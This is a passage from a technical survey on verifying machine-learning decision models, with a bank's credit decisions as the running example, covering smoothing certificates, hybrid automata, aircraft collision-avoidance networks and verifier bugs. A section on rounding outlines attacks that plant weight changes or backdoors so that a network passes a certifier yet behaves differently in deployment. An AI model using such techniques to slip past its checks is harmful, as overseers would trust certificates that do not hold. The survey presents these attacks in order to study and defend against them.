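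A shortcut is to number the categories and add Gaussian noise to the codes. Li (2026) does this in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* for network traffic records, which a large language model reads as text and sorts into types of attack. Li adds noise only to the fields that an attacker can set directly, such as ports, packet sizes and flags, and rounds each noisy code to the nearest category.

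The mathematics is valid, because rounding can count as part of the model, but the certificate depends on the arbitrary distances between codes. One dataset has three protocols, with codes 0.5 apart, and 66 services, with codes about 0.015 apart. A radius of 0.15 covers no change of protocol, but it covers a change to any service up to nine places away in the list. It also covers no change of flag, because flags have codes 0 and 1. An attacker can still set a flag, and the certificate then doesn't apply, although Li calls the bound conservative for flags because no shift within it can flip one. Li leaves a fully rigorous certificate for mixed fields, with discrete noise for the categories, to future work. The hybrid method provides one, but its categories are noisier.

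The study is more informative about how training affects certified accuracy. A model trained without noisy records may classify them erratically, and the vote then has no clear winner. On two datasets, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was between 14% and 57% for models trained without noisy records. It rose to between 68% and 100% when the training data included two noisy copies of each record. On a third dataset, two noisy copies gave only 4% and 10% for the two models tested, while four gave 76% and 69%. But on one of the first two datasets, going from two copies to four lowered one model's certified accuracy from 76% to 61%.

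Each certificate used only 200 votes, because each vote requires running a language model with 8 billion parameters. With 200 votes and σ = 0.25, the radius cannot exceed 0.46, even if all the votes agree.

### What the guarantee covers

A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed model. If the bank uses the vote as a check but decides with the original model, the certificate doesn't cover the decision. For example, the original model might refuse anyone with a debt ratio between 0.312 and 0.314. Few noisy copies would fall in that range, so the vote could favor approval by a wide margin for an applicant the original model refuses.

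When the bank estimates p by sampling, each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. Delattre and colleagues cap this chance at 1% and Li at 0.1%. At 0.1%, a bank that certifies 10,000 applications should expect up to 10 false certificates. To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 are valid, it can divide the 0.1% equally among them, which leaves 0.00001% for each. If all 10,000 copies of a record get the same decision and σ = 0.25, this stricter limit reduces the radius only from 0.80 to 0.74.

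The error limit also assumes that the attacker can't predict the noise, so the bank has to draw new noise for each application. An applicant who can resubmit the same form gets a new draw each time, so the bank has to count every attempt when it divides the error limit.

Some methods give a weaker guarantee in exchange for less computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the full certificate with a test calibrated on sample data. In the paper's main image experiment, standard smoothing ran the model 2,000 times per image and certified 70% of the images. The calibrated test certified 56% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to determine the majority vote.

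The calibration ensures that in at most 5% of cases, on average, the test approves an input whose prediction an attacker has changed. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that this limit may not hold for a particular input or group. A lender could meet it overall even if most of the errors fell on self-employed applicants.

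## Hybrid-systems verification of repeated decisions

The methods described so far check one decision at a time and take the record as given. But many decisions come in a series, and each one changes the next record. If a bank freezes a credit line, the customer can't spend from it, so the balance at the next review depends on the bank's earlier decision. Every decision can pass its check while the series ends in a large loss. To cover the whole series, a verifier also needs a description of what happens between decisions.

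A hybrid system is a process with both discrete modes and continuously changing quantities. Engineers developed the theory for machines such as cars and aircraft, in which software switches modes and physics determines how the quantities change. The system's state is a mixed record, with the mode as a categorical field and the quantities as numerical fields.

### A credit line as a hybrid automaton

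A *hybrid automaton* describes such a system with a list of modes and three kinds of rule. A *flow* gives the rate at which the numbers change in a mode, a *guard* is the condition for switching to another mode, and a *reset* changes the numbers at the moment of the switch.

In this invented example, a credit line can be normal, on watch or frozen. A clock triggers a review once a month and then resets to zero. The bank doesn't know exactly how much the customer will spend or repay, so the model represents each flow as a range.

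| Mode | Change in balance per month | Switch at the review |
|---|---|---|
| normal | −£100 to +£400 | to watch at £3,000 or more, adding a £50 fee |
| watch | −£200 to +£200 | to frozen at £3,500 or more; to normal at £2,500 or less |
| frozen | −£300 to £0 | to watch at £3,000 or less |

The *reachable set* contains every combination of mode and balance that the account could reach. Suppose the account starts in normal mode with a balance between £2,700 and £2,900. After a month, the balance is between £2,600 and £3,300. The guard splits this range at £3,000. If the balance is below £3,000, the account stays in normal mode. Otherwise it moves to watch mode, and the fee raises its balance to between £3,050 and £3,350.

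In the second month, the two parts follow different flows. The normal part spreads to a range of £2,500 to £3,400, and the guard splits it again. The watch part spreads to a range of £2,850 to £3,550, so some of these accounts reach the freezing threshold.

| | Normal | Watch | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | £2,700–2,900 | none | none |
| after one review | £2,600 to just under £3,000 | £3,050–3,350 | none |
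| after two reviews | £2,500 to just under £3,000 | £2,850 to just under £3,500 | £3,500–3,550 |

The highest possible balance after two months is therefore £3,550. A program that stored the modes and the balances separately would overestimate it. After the first review, it would record only that the mode is normal or watch and that the balance is between £2,600 and £3,350. It would have to allow for a normal account at £3,350, which could grow to £3,750. No such account exists, so if the bank's limit were £3,700, the program would raise a false alarm.

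### Why errors build up

The credit line has one balance and constant rates, so its reachable set consists of simple ranges. With several quantities and curved flows, the exact set soon becomes too complicated to store. Reachability tools therefore enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box or a polytope (a shape with flat sides). If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it contains one, the system may be able to reach that state, or the state may lie only in the extra space added by the enclosure.

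Each enclosure is the starting point for the next step, so the extra space accumulates. For example, suppose a flow rotates a square by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the program encloses the result in a new box each time, then after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true square, which hasn't grown.

Mode switches make this worse. A guard cuts the set into irregular pieces, and the program has to enclose each piece again. If the enclosure overlaps a guard that the true set never reaches, the program must follow a mode that the system would never enter. The number of mode sequences can also grow exponentially. Three modes allow up to 3<sup>12</sup>, or about 531,000, sequences in a year of monthly reviews. Programs limit this growth by merging pieces that are in the same mode, but the merged enclosure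 usually covers extra space.

The usual remedy is to split the starting set into small parts and analyse each separately. This keeps the enclosures tight, but the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of quantities that need splitting.

### A fixed number of steps as one MILP

Instead of passing sets forward, a verifier can encode several steps at once and let a solver search for a dangerous sequence. Alberto Bemporad and Manfred Morari introduced a standard form for this in 1999, the *mixed logical dynamical system*:

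x(t+1) = A x(t) + B₁u(t) + B₂δ(t) + B₃z(t)
E₂δ(t) + E₃z(t) ≤ E₁u(t) + E₄x(t) + E₅

Here x is the state, u is the outside input, δ holds binary variables for modes and guards, and z holds helper variables for products of a binary variable and a number. The other letters are fixed matrices and a fixed vector.

For the credit line, let n, w and f be one-hot columns for normal, watch and frozen. The balance at the end of the month is b′ = b + r, where the change r satisfies

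−100n − 200w − 300f ≤ r ≤ 400n + 200w.

A binary variable g records whether the balance has reached £3,000, using the same big-M method as for a ReLU unit:

b′ ≥ 3,000 − M(1 − g)
b′ ≤ 3,000 + Mg

Another binary variable, s, is 1 when a normal account moves to watch. The constraints s ≤ n, s ≤ g and s ≥ n + g − 1 make it 1 exactly when n and g are both 1, and the new balance is b′ + 50s. The other switches work similarly. To check two months, the verifier writes two copies of these constraints and uses the results of the first month as the start of the second. It then maximises the balance, and the solver returns a maximum of £3,550.

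This method doesn't accumulate error, because the solver handles the whole sequence exactly. But the proof covers only the months in the encoding, and each month adds binary variables. With eight variables a month, a one-year check has 96. If a neural network makes the decisions, each month also needs its own copy of the network. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies physical systems controlled by neural networks, notes that such encodings don't scale to large networks.

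### What no algorithm can decide

A bank would prefer a guarantee that holds for as long as the account exists, but no algorithm can always provide one for hybrid automata in general. Whether an automaton can ever reach a given mode is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every automaton. This holds even if every quantity changes at a constant rate in each mode. The proof stores the counters of a simple computer in the automaton's numbers, for instance by representing a count of n as 1/2<sup>n</sup>. A program that could always decide reachability could then also decide whether any given computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

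Some restricted classes are decidable:

- In a *timed automaton*, every number is a clock that runs at the same speed, and the guards compare clocks with constants.
- In an *initialised rectangular automaton*, each rate lies in a fixed range, but a number must reset to a value from a fixed range whenever its range of rates changes.
- If every quantity is a whole number within fixed limits, the system has finitely many states and a program can search them all.

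The credit line isn't an initialised rectangular automaton, because its balance changes at a different rate after a switch of mode but isn't reset. Resetting it would make verification easier, but no lender would do that. But if the bank rounds balances to whole pounds between £0 and £4,000, the account has only 3 × 4,001 = 12,003 states at its reviews, and the question is easy to answer.

Undecidability also doesn't prevent a proof for a particular automaton. It only means that no method works for all of them.

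### Proofs for unlimited time

A verifier can prove that a system stays safe forever by finding an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, stays true through every step and rules out the unsafe states. For the credit line, one such condition is that after every review, normal accounts are below £3,000, watch accounts are below £3,500 and frozen accounts are at most £3,700.

- A normal account ends the month below £3,400. If it moves to watch, the fee brings it to less than £3,450, which is within the watch limit.
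- A watch account ends the month below £3,700. If it has reached £3,500, it freezes within the frozen limit.
- A frozen account can't grow, and it returns to watch only at £3,000 or less.

The balance therefore never exceeds £3,700, however many months pass. The argument considers only one month.

*Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for such proofs. It describes a system as a small program that can contain choices, loops and differential equations. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α, so the claim about the credit line is

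start → [(month; review)\*] b ≤ 3,700,

where the star means "repeat any number of times". A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks the proof, but a person often has to supply the invariant.

The same idea works when a learned model chooses the mode. Suppose the bank replaces its fixed thresholds with a neural network that also considers income and payment history. The network may choose any mode it likes within these limits, which apply after any fee:

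| Mode chosen | Highest balance allowed |
|---|---|
| normal | £3,300 |
| watch | £3,500 |
| frozen | £3,700 |

If the balance is within the limit for its mode, it can't exceed £3,700 a month later. At the next review, the network again has at least one allowed choice, because it can freeze the account without charging a fee. The bank therefore only has to prove that the network obeys the table for every possible record with a balance of up to £3,700. This is a global property of a single decision, which the verifiers for neural networks and tree ensembles can check.

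Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turn this into a general method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start from a *control envelope*, a set of allowed actions already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. Their method derives the condition a network must meet to stay inside the envelope, then uses a network verifier to check it. They prove that the envelope's guarantee holds for unlimited time for any network that meets the condition.

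Physical envelopes usually contain products. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight lines and check any counterexample against the exact formula. They also split the condition into cases more efficiently, producing about 19,000 queries for an aircraft system where a simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

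### Collision avoidance with 45 networks

The best-known test of these ideas is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It regularly issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advisory in tables of more than 2 GB, which are too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposed replacement, a set of 45 small neural networks that needs about 3 MB.

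There are 45 networks because the designers split two of the seven inputs into cases. These are the previous advisory, which has five values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values. Each of the 5 × 9 combinations has its own network with 300 ReLU units. The remaining inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, so each network receives only numbers. The designers have in effect built the enumeration of categories into the system.

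#### Single networks

Researchers first checked the networks one at a time. One standard property requires a network to command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this in 2017 for 42 of the 45 networks; the property doesn't apply to the other three. Ladner and colleagues report that the original proofs took between seconds and days. The annual network verification competition still uses ACAS Xu as a benchmark, with ten properties and 186 instances.

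But a turn can be too late or in the wrong direction, and the system may change its advice a second later. Proving that the aircraft avoid a collision requires a model of how they move.

#### The closed loop

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove this for the full range of speeds and angles. They made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed.

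They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, so they could run each network on every possible input instead of reasoning about its units. They then worked backwards from every possible collision, defined as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation:

1. Divide all the collision states into about 1.27 million parts.
2. For each part, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
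3. Keep only the earlier states in which the network would really have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the path goes back to a point where the aircraft were out of range of each other.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original system, without rounding, also collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These numbers describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the collision's cause.

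Limiting the system's own aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second made it possible to prove safety. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies only to the system with rounding, so an operator would have to use that version. There was another collision just below this speed range, at 964 feet per second. Random testing would probably have missed it, because in 150 million simulated encounters of the same type, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 343 feet per second.

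#### Results that depend on the pilot

Real aircraft collision avoidance systems aren't fully public, so *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduces two open-source imitations, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, and verifies both with a reachability method. VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend and has a separate network for each of the nine possible previous advisories.

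Teuber and colleagues later checked eight VerticalCAS networks, each with 270 ReLU units, against an envelope for unlimited time, assuming that the other aircraft was flying level. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one counterexample, a pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute is then told to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

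These results don't necessarily contradict the 2019 proofs, because the two make different assumptions about the aircraft and the pilot. But they show why calling a system "verified" means little without specifying the model of its surroundings.

An engineer can use a list of unsafe regions to repair the system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies a design that stores the original table's answers for selected boxes of inputs. The system checks these boxes first and runs the neural network only if the input lies outside all of them.

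### Tree ensembles that choose actions

A *policy* is a model that chooses an action in every state. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) presented the first verification method designed for tree-ensemble policies. The policy has to reach a goal without passing through an unsafe state. In one test problem, based on logistics at Airbus, aircraft parts arrive in the wrong order and the policy stores them on racks. A state is unsafe if every rack is full.

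*Predicate abstraction* groups states by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about them. For the credit line, the questions might be whether the balance is at least £3,000 and whether the account is frozen. The program draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy could move at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from the start to an unsafe group, the policy is safe. If a chain exists but no real sequence of states follows it, the program adds a question that separates the wrongly grouped states, then tries again.

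Jain and colleagues use Veritas, the search tool for tree ensembles, to decide whether an arrow exists. Veritas accepts only a separate range for each field, so they enforce a rule such as y = x + 3 by adding trees that give the action a large penalty whenever the rule doesn't hold. Veritas was at least ten times as fast as Gurobi and the SMT solver Z3 on all but the smallest problems.

Each tree ensemble was trained to imitate a neural network. The ensembles usually performed about as well as the networks and were often orders of magnitude faster to verify. Most test problems had whole-number state variables with fixed limits, but one involved a robot with real-valued positions and sensor readings.

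Schubert and Höller tackle the whole-number problems differently in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026). They store sets of states in binary decision diagrams, which resemble the diagrams in XCount but end only in "true" or "false". Starting from the initial states, the program repeatedly computes all the states that the policy can reach next. It stops when it finds an unsafe state or when no new states appear. In the second case, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

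The program can compute the ensemble's action for every state in advance, or compute it at each step for only the states just reached. The table shows times in seconds, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. For the advance method, it shows the time of the fastest of several versions.

| Problem | Ensemble | Predicate abstraction | Search, actions computed in advance | Search, actions computed at each step |
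|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 6 | boosted, 20 trees, depth 8 | 3,153 | unsolved | 138 |
| Blocksworld 6 | forest, 10 trees, depth 10 | 2,118 | 430 | 12 |
| Blocksworld 8 | boosted, 30 trees, depth 8 | 12,140 | unsolved | 1,459 |
| Blocksworld 8 | forest, 30 trees, depth 15 | unsolved | 4,339 | unsolved |
| Transport | forest, 20 trees, depth 15 | unsolved | 3,472 | unsolved |
| Airbus racks 6 | forest, 20 trees, depth 6 | 26 | unsolved | 4 |

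Of the 30 policies, predicate abstraction settled 26 and the step-by-step search settled 27. All but one were settled by at least one method. The ensembles had at most 30 trees, a tenth of the number in a typical fraud model, and the largest took over an hour. Restricting the model further may help. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Scherer Putrich, Nico Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that formula neural networks, which are easier to interpret than ordinary ones, often learn competitive policies and are much faster to verify.

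### Results from ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools for hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 benchmarks in the category for neural-network controllers. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones as they had then, although one tool had become much faster.

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front suddenly slows down and the tools must prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved this, with run times between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. Teuber and colleagues' method took 47 to 300 seconds on a simpler cruise-control problem, but it covers unlimited time.

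Splitting the starting set can make verification slow. On a benchmark with a small flying robot, CROWN-Reach, which extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN, divided the set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. CORA used a more flexible type of enclosure and finished in 33 seconds, while JuliaReach couldn't complete the proof.

A controller's training can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. In a navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of uncertain states.

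Two benchmarks remain particularly difficult. One is a pole balanced on a cart, where the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds that the proof must cover. Only CORA verified it, and only after each side of the starting set was reduced to 40% of its length. The other is a spacecraft docking problem whose speed limit depends on distance, which no tool solved. CORA's reachable set kept expanding, even though its simulations looked stable.

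All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand units and 12 inputs. VerticalCAS is the closest benchmark to a mixed record because its previous advisory is a category. CORA and JuliaReach don't support its multiple networks directly, so their developers wrote special programs for it. Every tool used a fixed rule for the pilot's acceleration instead of covering all the possible choices, and the result could depend on the rule. For one initial rate of descent, the system was safe for ten seconds if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration but unsafe if the pilot chose the worst one.

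Assumptions about how often a controller acts can also reverse a verification result. Three tools proved a pendulum controller safe when it acted every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as acting continuously and found a violation.

### Can a bank use these methods?

Engineers know an aircraft's equations of motion and can measure how far it departs from them, but a borrower has no such equations. The range of −£100 to +£400 a month in the credit-line example could come from past accounts, but someone who has just lost a job may behave unlike any previous customer. The bank's own decisions also change behaviour. A customer who expects a freeze may spend as much as possible before the next review, and past data from a more lenient bank wouldn't show this.

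Wider ranges make the model safer but the result less useful. If a normal account could grow by £1,000 a month, a balance just under £3,000 could reach nearly £4,000 before the bank noticed, so the £3,700 limit would no longer hold.

The bank can avoid this problem by enforcing the range instead of estimating it. If its payment system declines any purchase that would raise a normal account's balance by more than £400 in a month, the bank's software enforces the upper end of the flow. Fees, interest, permissions and the steps of a benefit claim also follow written rules, as do many of the records that an AI agent changes over several steps. For these parts of a process, a hybrid automaton can be as accurate as the software that implements the rules.

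Enforced rules can limit what the bank lends, but they can't make a customer repay. In the credit-line model, a frozen balance may fall by £300 a month or not at all, so an account can stay frozen forever. The bank can prove that it never loses more than £3,700 on the account, but not that a customer ever leaves the frozen mode. Many questions that matter to applicants, such as whether a refused applicant eventually qualifies or whether a benefit cut pushes a family into debt, also depend on how people and the economy respond. A proof would only be as reliable as the bank's guess about those responses.

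## Where a valid proof can miss the running system

A proof that makes no assumptions about customers can still fail to describe the bank's running system. A verifier analyses a mathematical copy of the model, while the bank runs software that reads a form, turns it into numbers and calculates with limited precision. Any of these steps can make the software behave differently from the copy.

### Rounding in neural networks

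Most network verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, assume that the network calculates with real numbers. Deployed networks usually use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, and round the result of every operation. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart. If a program adds 1,000,000 to a score of 0.03 and then subtracts 1,000,000, the result is 0. A bank that approves loans with positive scores would then refuse this applicant, even though the score is positive in exact arithmetic.

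*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on verification guarantees. Jia and Rinard searched for inputs on which the running network violated a property that the verifier had certified. Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the output. A verifier that ignores rounding doesn't detect it.

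Both attacks targeted complete verifiers, which certify inputs up to the point where the decision changes. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) asked whether a more cautious method leaves enough room for rounding error. Lipschitz-based certification computes a constant L, an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. It certifies a decision if the margin is greater than Lε. L is usually an overestimate, so most certified inputs have a larger margin than they need.

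Murray attacked a certifier that had a machine-checked proof of its own correctness and calculated in exact fractions. The certifier still issued false certificates for all three image classifiers tested. These certificates covered tiny changes, with radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search among ordinary test images found none at the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3.

That changed when the attacker could set the network's weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at the usual radius. The network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. But for 24 of the certified images, the search found another image within the radius that the running network labelled differently. With the same change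 to the other two networks, it found such counterexamples for 204 and 370 certified images. A lender that buys a scoring model from an outside supplier could in principle face this attack.

The remedy is to put a limit on the rounding error and subtract it. If m̂(x) is the margin that the running network produces, Murray's check is

m̂(x) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ limits the rounding error on the observed record and E₂ limits it on every record within ε. Both terms are necessary because L applies only to the exact network. The argument has to move from the computed margin to the exact one, then to the changed record, and then back to a computed margin. The new check rejected every false certificate that the attacks had found.

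One of Murray's tests used a table of particle-physics data with 28 numerical fields and no categories. The largest network had five hidden layers of 1,024 units.

| Method | Share of 500,000 records certified |
|---|---|
| exact arithmetic assumed | 82.9% |
| rounding error limited in advance | 76.8% |
| rounding error partly measured with a 64-bit copy | 81.6% |

The last two methods took about 4 and 14 milliseconds per record on a laptop. With 16-bit numbers, the rounding limits were so large that the method certified nothing.

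Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In the example with 0.03, subtracting the million before adding the score gives 0.03 instead of 0. Parallel processors can add terms in a different order between runs, and ONNX, the standard file format for verification, doesn't record the order. Murray's limits hold for any order of addition within a layer, but not for software that merges layers or for processors that round in unusual ways. Ladner and colleagues specified the software versions for checking counterexamples in the 2026 competition, because an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it depending on the version.

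A designer can avoid much of this by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The logic-gate networks tested on German Credit and the Adult data go further by calculating only with bits.

### Matching XGBoost's numbers

Tree ensembles use only comparisons and additions, so a verifier can match them much more closely, but rounding can still cause a mismatch. XGBoost sends a record left if its value is below the threshold and right otherwise. Suppose a tree splits the debt ratio at 0.30. XGBoost stores the threshold as the nearest 32-bit number, about 0.300000012. It rounds an applicant's ratio of 0.30 to the same number, which isn't below the threshold, so the record goes right. A verifier that uses the stored threshold but keeps the applicant's ratio at exactly 0.30 would send the record left.

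*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* avoids this by converting thresholds, leaf values and inputs to 32-bit numbers before passing them to the solver. It also adds the base score, a constant that XGBoost stores separately from the trees. Omitting this constant would shift every score. Finally, the study ran every counterexample through the real model and confirmed that the scores agreed.

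The perturbation set needs the same treatment. A proof for ratios from 0.25 to 0.30 doesn't cover 0.300000012, which is what the model receives when the form contains 0.30. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the bank only has to round the two ends of the range as XGBoost does.

The solver's score can still differ from XGBoost's, because only XGBoost rounds as it adds up the leaves. For 300 trees with leaf values between −0.1 and 0.1, the standard bound on rounding error limits the difference to about 0.0005. The bank can allow for it by requiring approved scores to stay above 0.001 instead of above 0. Running counterexamples through the model wouldn't reveal this problem, because a false proof produces no counterexample.

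### Scaling, missing values and unknown categories

Most proofs cover the model but not the software that prepares its inputs. Suppose a bank's software subtracts an average of £40,000 from each applicant's income and divides the result by a standard deviation of £20,000. A proof for scaled incomes from −0.2 to 0.2 then covers £36,000 to £44,000. If the bank updates the average to £44,000, the same proof covers £40,000 to £48,000, and an applicant on £38,000 no longer has a guarantee. Scaling is a linear calculation, so the bank can include it in the verified network as an extra first layer. For tree models, it can convert the thresholds back to pounds.

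Missing values can produce results that no number would. XGBoost learns a default direction for them at every split. If two trees both split income at £40,000, one may send a missing income to the lower side and the other to the higher side. The input then reaches a pair of leaves that no actual income could reach together, so a verifier that treats income as a range never checks that pair. The verifier can cover this case by treating "missing" as an extra value of the field and checking it as a separate branch.

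Unknown categories cause a similar problem. When the input contains a new category, the one-hot encoder in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, can either stop with an error or put a zero in every column for that feature. The second option creates a record outside the inputs the proof covers.

In the original two-tree loan model, no unemployed applicant can get a loan, whatever the other fields contain. Suppose tree A checks the "temporary" column, then the "unemployed" column, and treats everyone else as salaried or self-employed. The company that supplies employment data then renames "unemployed" to "out of work", which the encoder doesn't recognise. For an applicant who rents, earns £42,000 and has a debt ratio of 0.30, the results are:

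| Employment entry | Four employment columns | Tree A | Tree B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salaried | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1 | +2 | approve |
| unemployed | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −3 | +2 | refuse |
| out of work | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1 | +2 | **approve** |

The proof is still correct, because it covers every record with a 1 in the "unemployed" column. It excluded the last row, which is all zeros, by requiring the columns to add up to exactly 1. If the bank requires a sum of at most 1 instead, the verifier also checks that row. The limit on changed categories can stay the same, because it counts a field as changed when the observed column drops to 0. For this model, the bank would learn that an unknown employment type can lead to approval. It could then refer such applications to staff before the model processes them.

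*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2026) shows that the encoding of categories can also help an attacker plant a backdoor in a model.

### From the bank's rules to encoded numbers

A bank states its rules in terms of people, jobs and pounds, while a verifier needs constraints on columns. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the *embedding gap*. Write e for the encoder, f for the model and u for the step that turns a score into a decision. The bank runs u(f(e(record))), so a complete argument has three parts:

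1. The model f satisfies the constraints on encoded numbers.
2. Any model that satisfies those constraints also obeys the bank's rule once e and u are attached.
3. If the decision obeys the rule, so does the program that acts on it.

An ordinary verifier proves only the first part. Suppose the model takes income in thousands of pounds, but the specification gives the range as 38,000 to 46,000. The verifier may prove approval for everyone in that range, but those are people who earn between £38 million and £46 million. Swapping the two limits is an even worse mistake. It leaves the set empty, so the verifier finds no counterexample and reports the property as proved. The bank can catch both mistakes by running some real applications through the production encoder and checking that they fall inside the set.

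Such mistakes are easy to miss when reading a specification. A VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the rule, so whoever writes it has to negate the rule by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example of a robustness condition that fits on one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines in the older version of the format. A specification can also be written correctly but check the wrong property, as with the pairwise searches that can't show whether a refusal could become an approval.

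Two tools let users write specifications at a higher level. CAISAR has a language with reusable definitions and can pass one specification to many verifiers. Vehicle also lets the user describe the encoder, and generates the low-level constraints from that description. It can export the result to Agda, a proof assistant, where the user can prove the third part of the argument. But Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, and its generated constraints are correct only if the user's description of the encoder matches the software in production.

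*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, by Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), shows how such a translation can work for rules about ranges. Each range becomes a box, "and" becomes the overlap of two regions, "or" their union, and "not" everything outside a region. "Income from £38,000 to £46,000, and either renting or living with family" becomes two boxes.

If a rule doesn't mention a field, the translation takes the field's limits from the data. A rule that seems to cover everyone may then cover only incomes within the range of the training data. The lateral-spreading study states its limits, which include 7,289 of the 7,291 sites in its data. Its proofs don't apply beyond them. A bank can make such limits safe by having its software send every application outside them to a person.

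### When the verifier has a bug

Verifiers are complicated programs that contain bugs. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as missing a counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, which its developer partly blamed on a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had 1. Vibecheck, the tool written with an AI coding agent, had none.

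The organisers can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false proof only if they know the right answer or another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks help them detect false proofs. SAT ReLU consists of logic puzzles with known answers, and SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find.

A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier output its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. The proof lists the inequalities that rule out a refusal in each branch of the search. For the one-unit network with score 0.25 − h, the inequalities give the contradictions 0.25 ≤ 0.2 when the unit is on, as before, and 0.25 ≤ 0 when it is off.

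The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and that the listed inequalities add up to each contradiction, regardless of how the verifier found them. Gokavarapu shows that the time to check one contradiction grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. But a proof can have an enormous number of branches. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that no method can keep all such proofs short unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

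Real proofs also contain *lemmas*, facts the verifier learned during the search, such as a narrower range for one unit. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) measured proofs from a version of Marabou that records them. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, an average proof had about 302,000 lemmas and final contradictions. Verification took 266 seconds and checking took another 66. On 57 of 180 questions, the verifier ran out of its 16 GB of memory. For one set of image classifiers, finding a proof took 21 minutes and checking it took 27.

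Many of the lemmas were unnecessary. The researchers traced which ones each contradiction relied on and deleted the rest. They also dropped a lemma if the contradiction still held without it. Across six benchmarks, their best method shortened proofs by 37% to 82% and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to verification time. The baseline was a verifier that already records proofs, so these figures don't include the full overhead of recording them.

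The checker has to be reliable too. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, so rounding could affect it as well. Another checker, written in the verification language Imandra, calculates exactly but runs more slowly. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes letting any solver find the proof, as long as it exports fractions that a small program can check exactly. *TorchLean* (2026) does the checking inside the proof assistant Lean, using limits computed by outside solvers.

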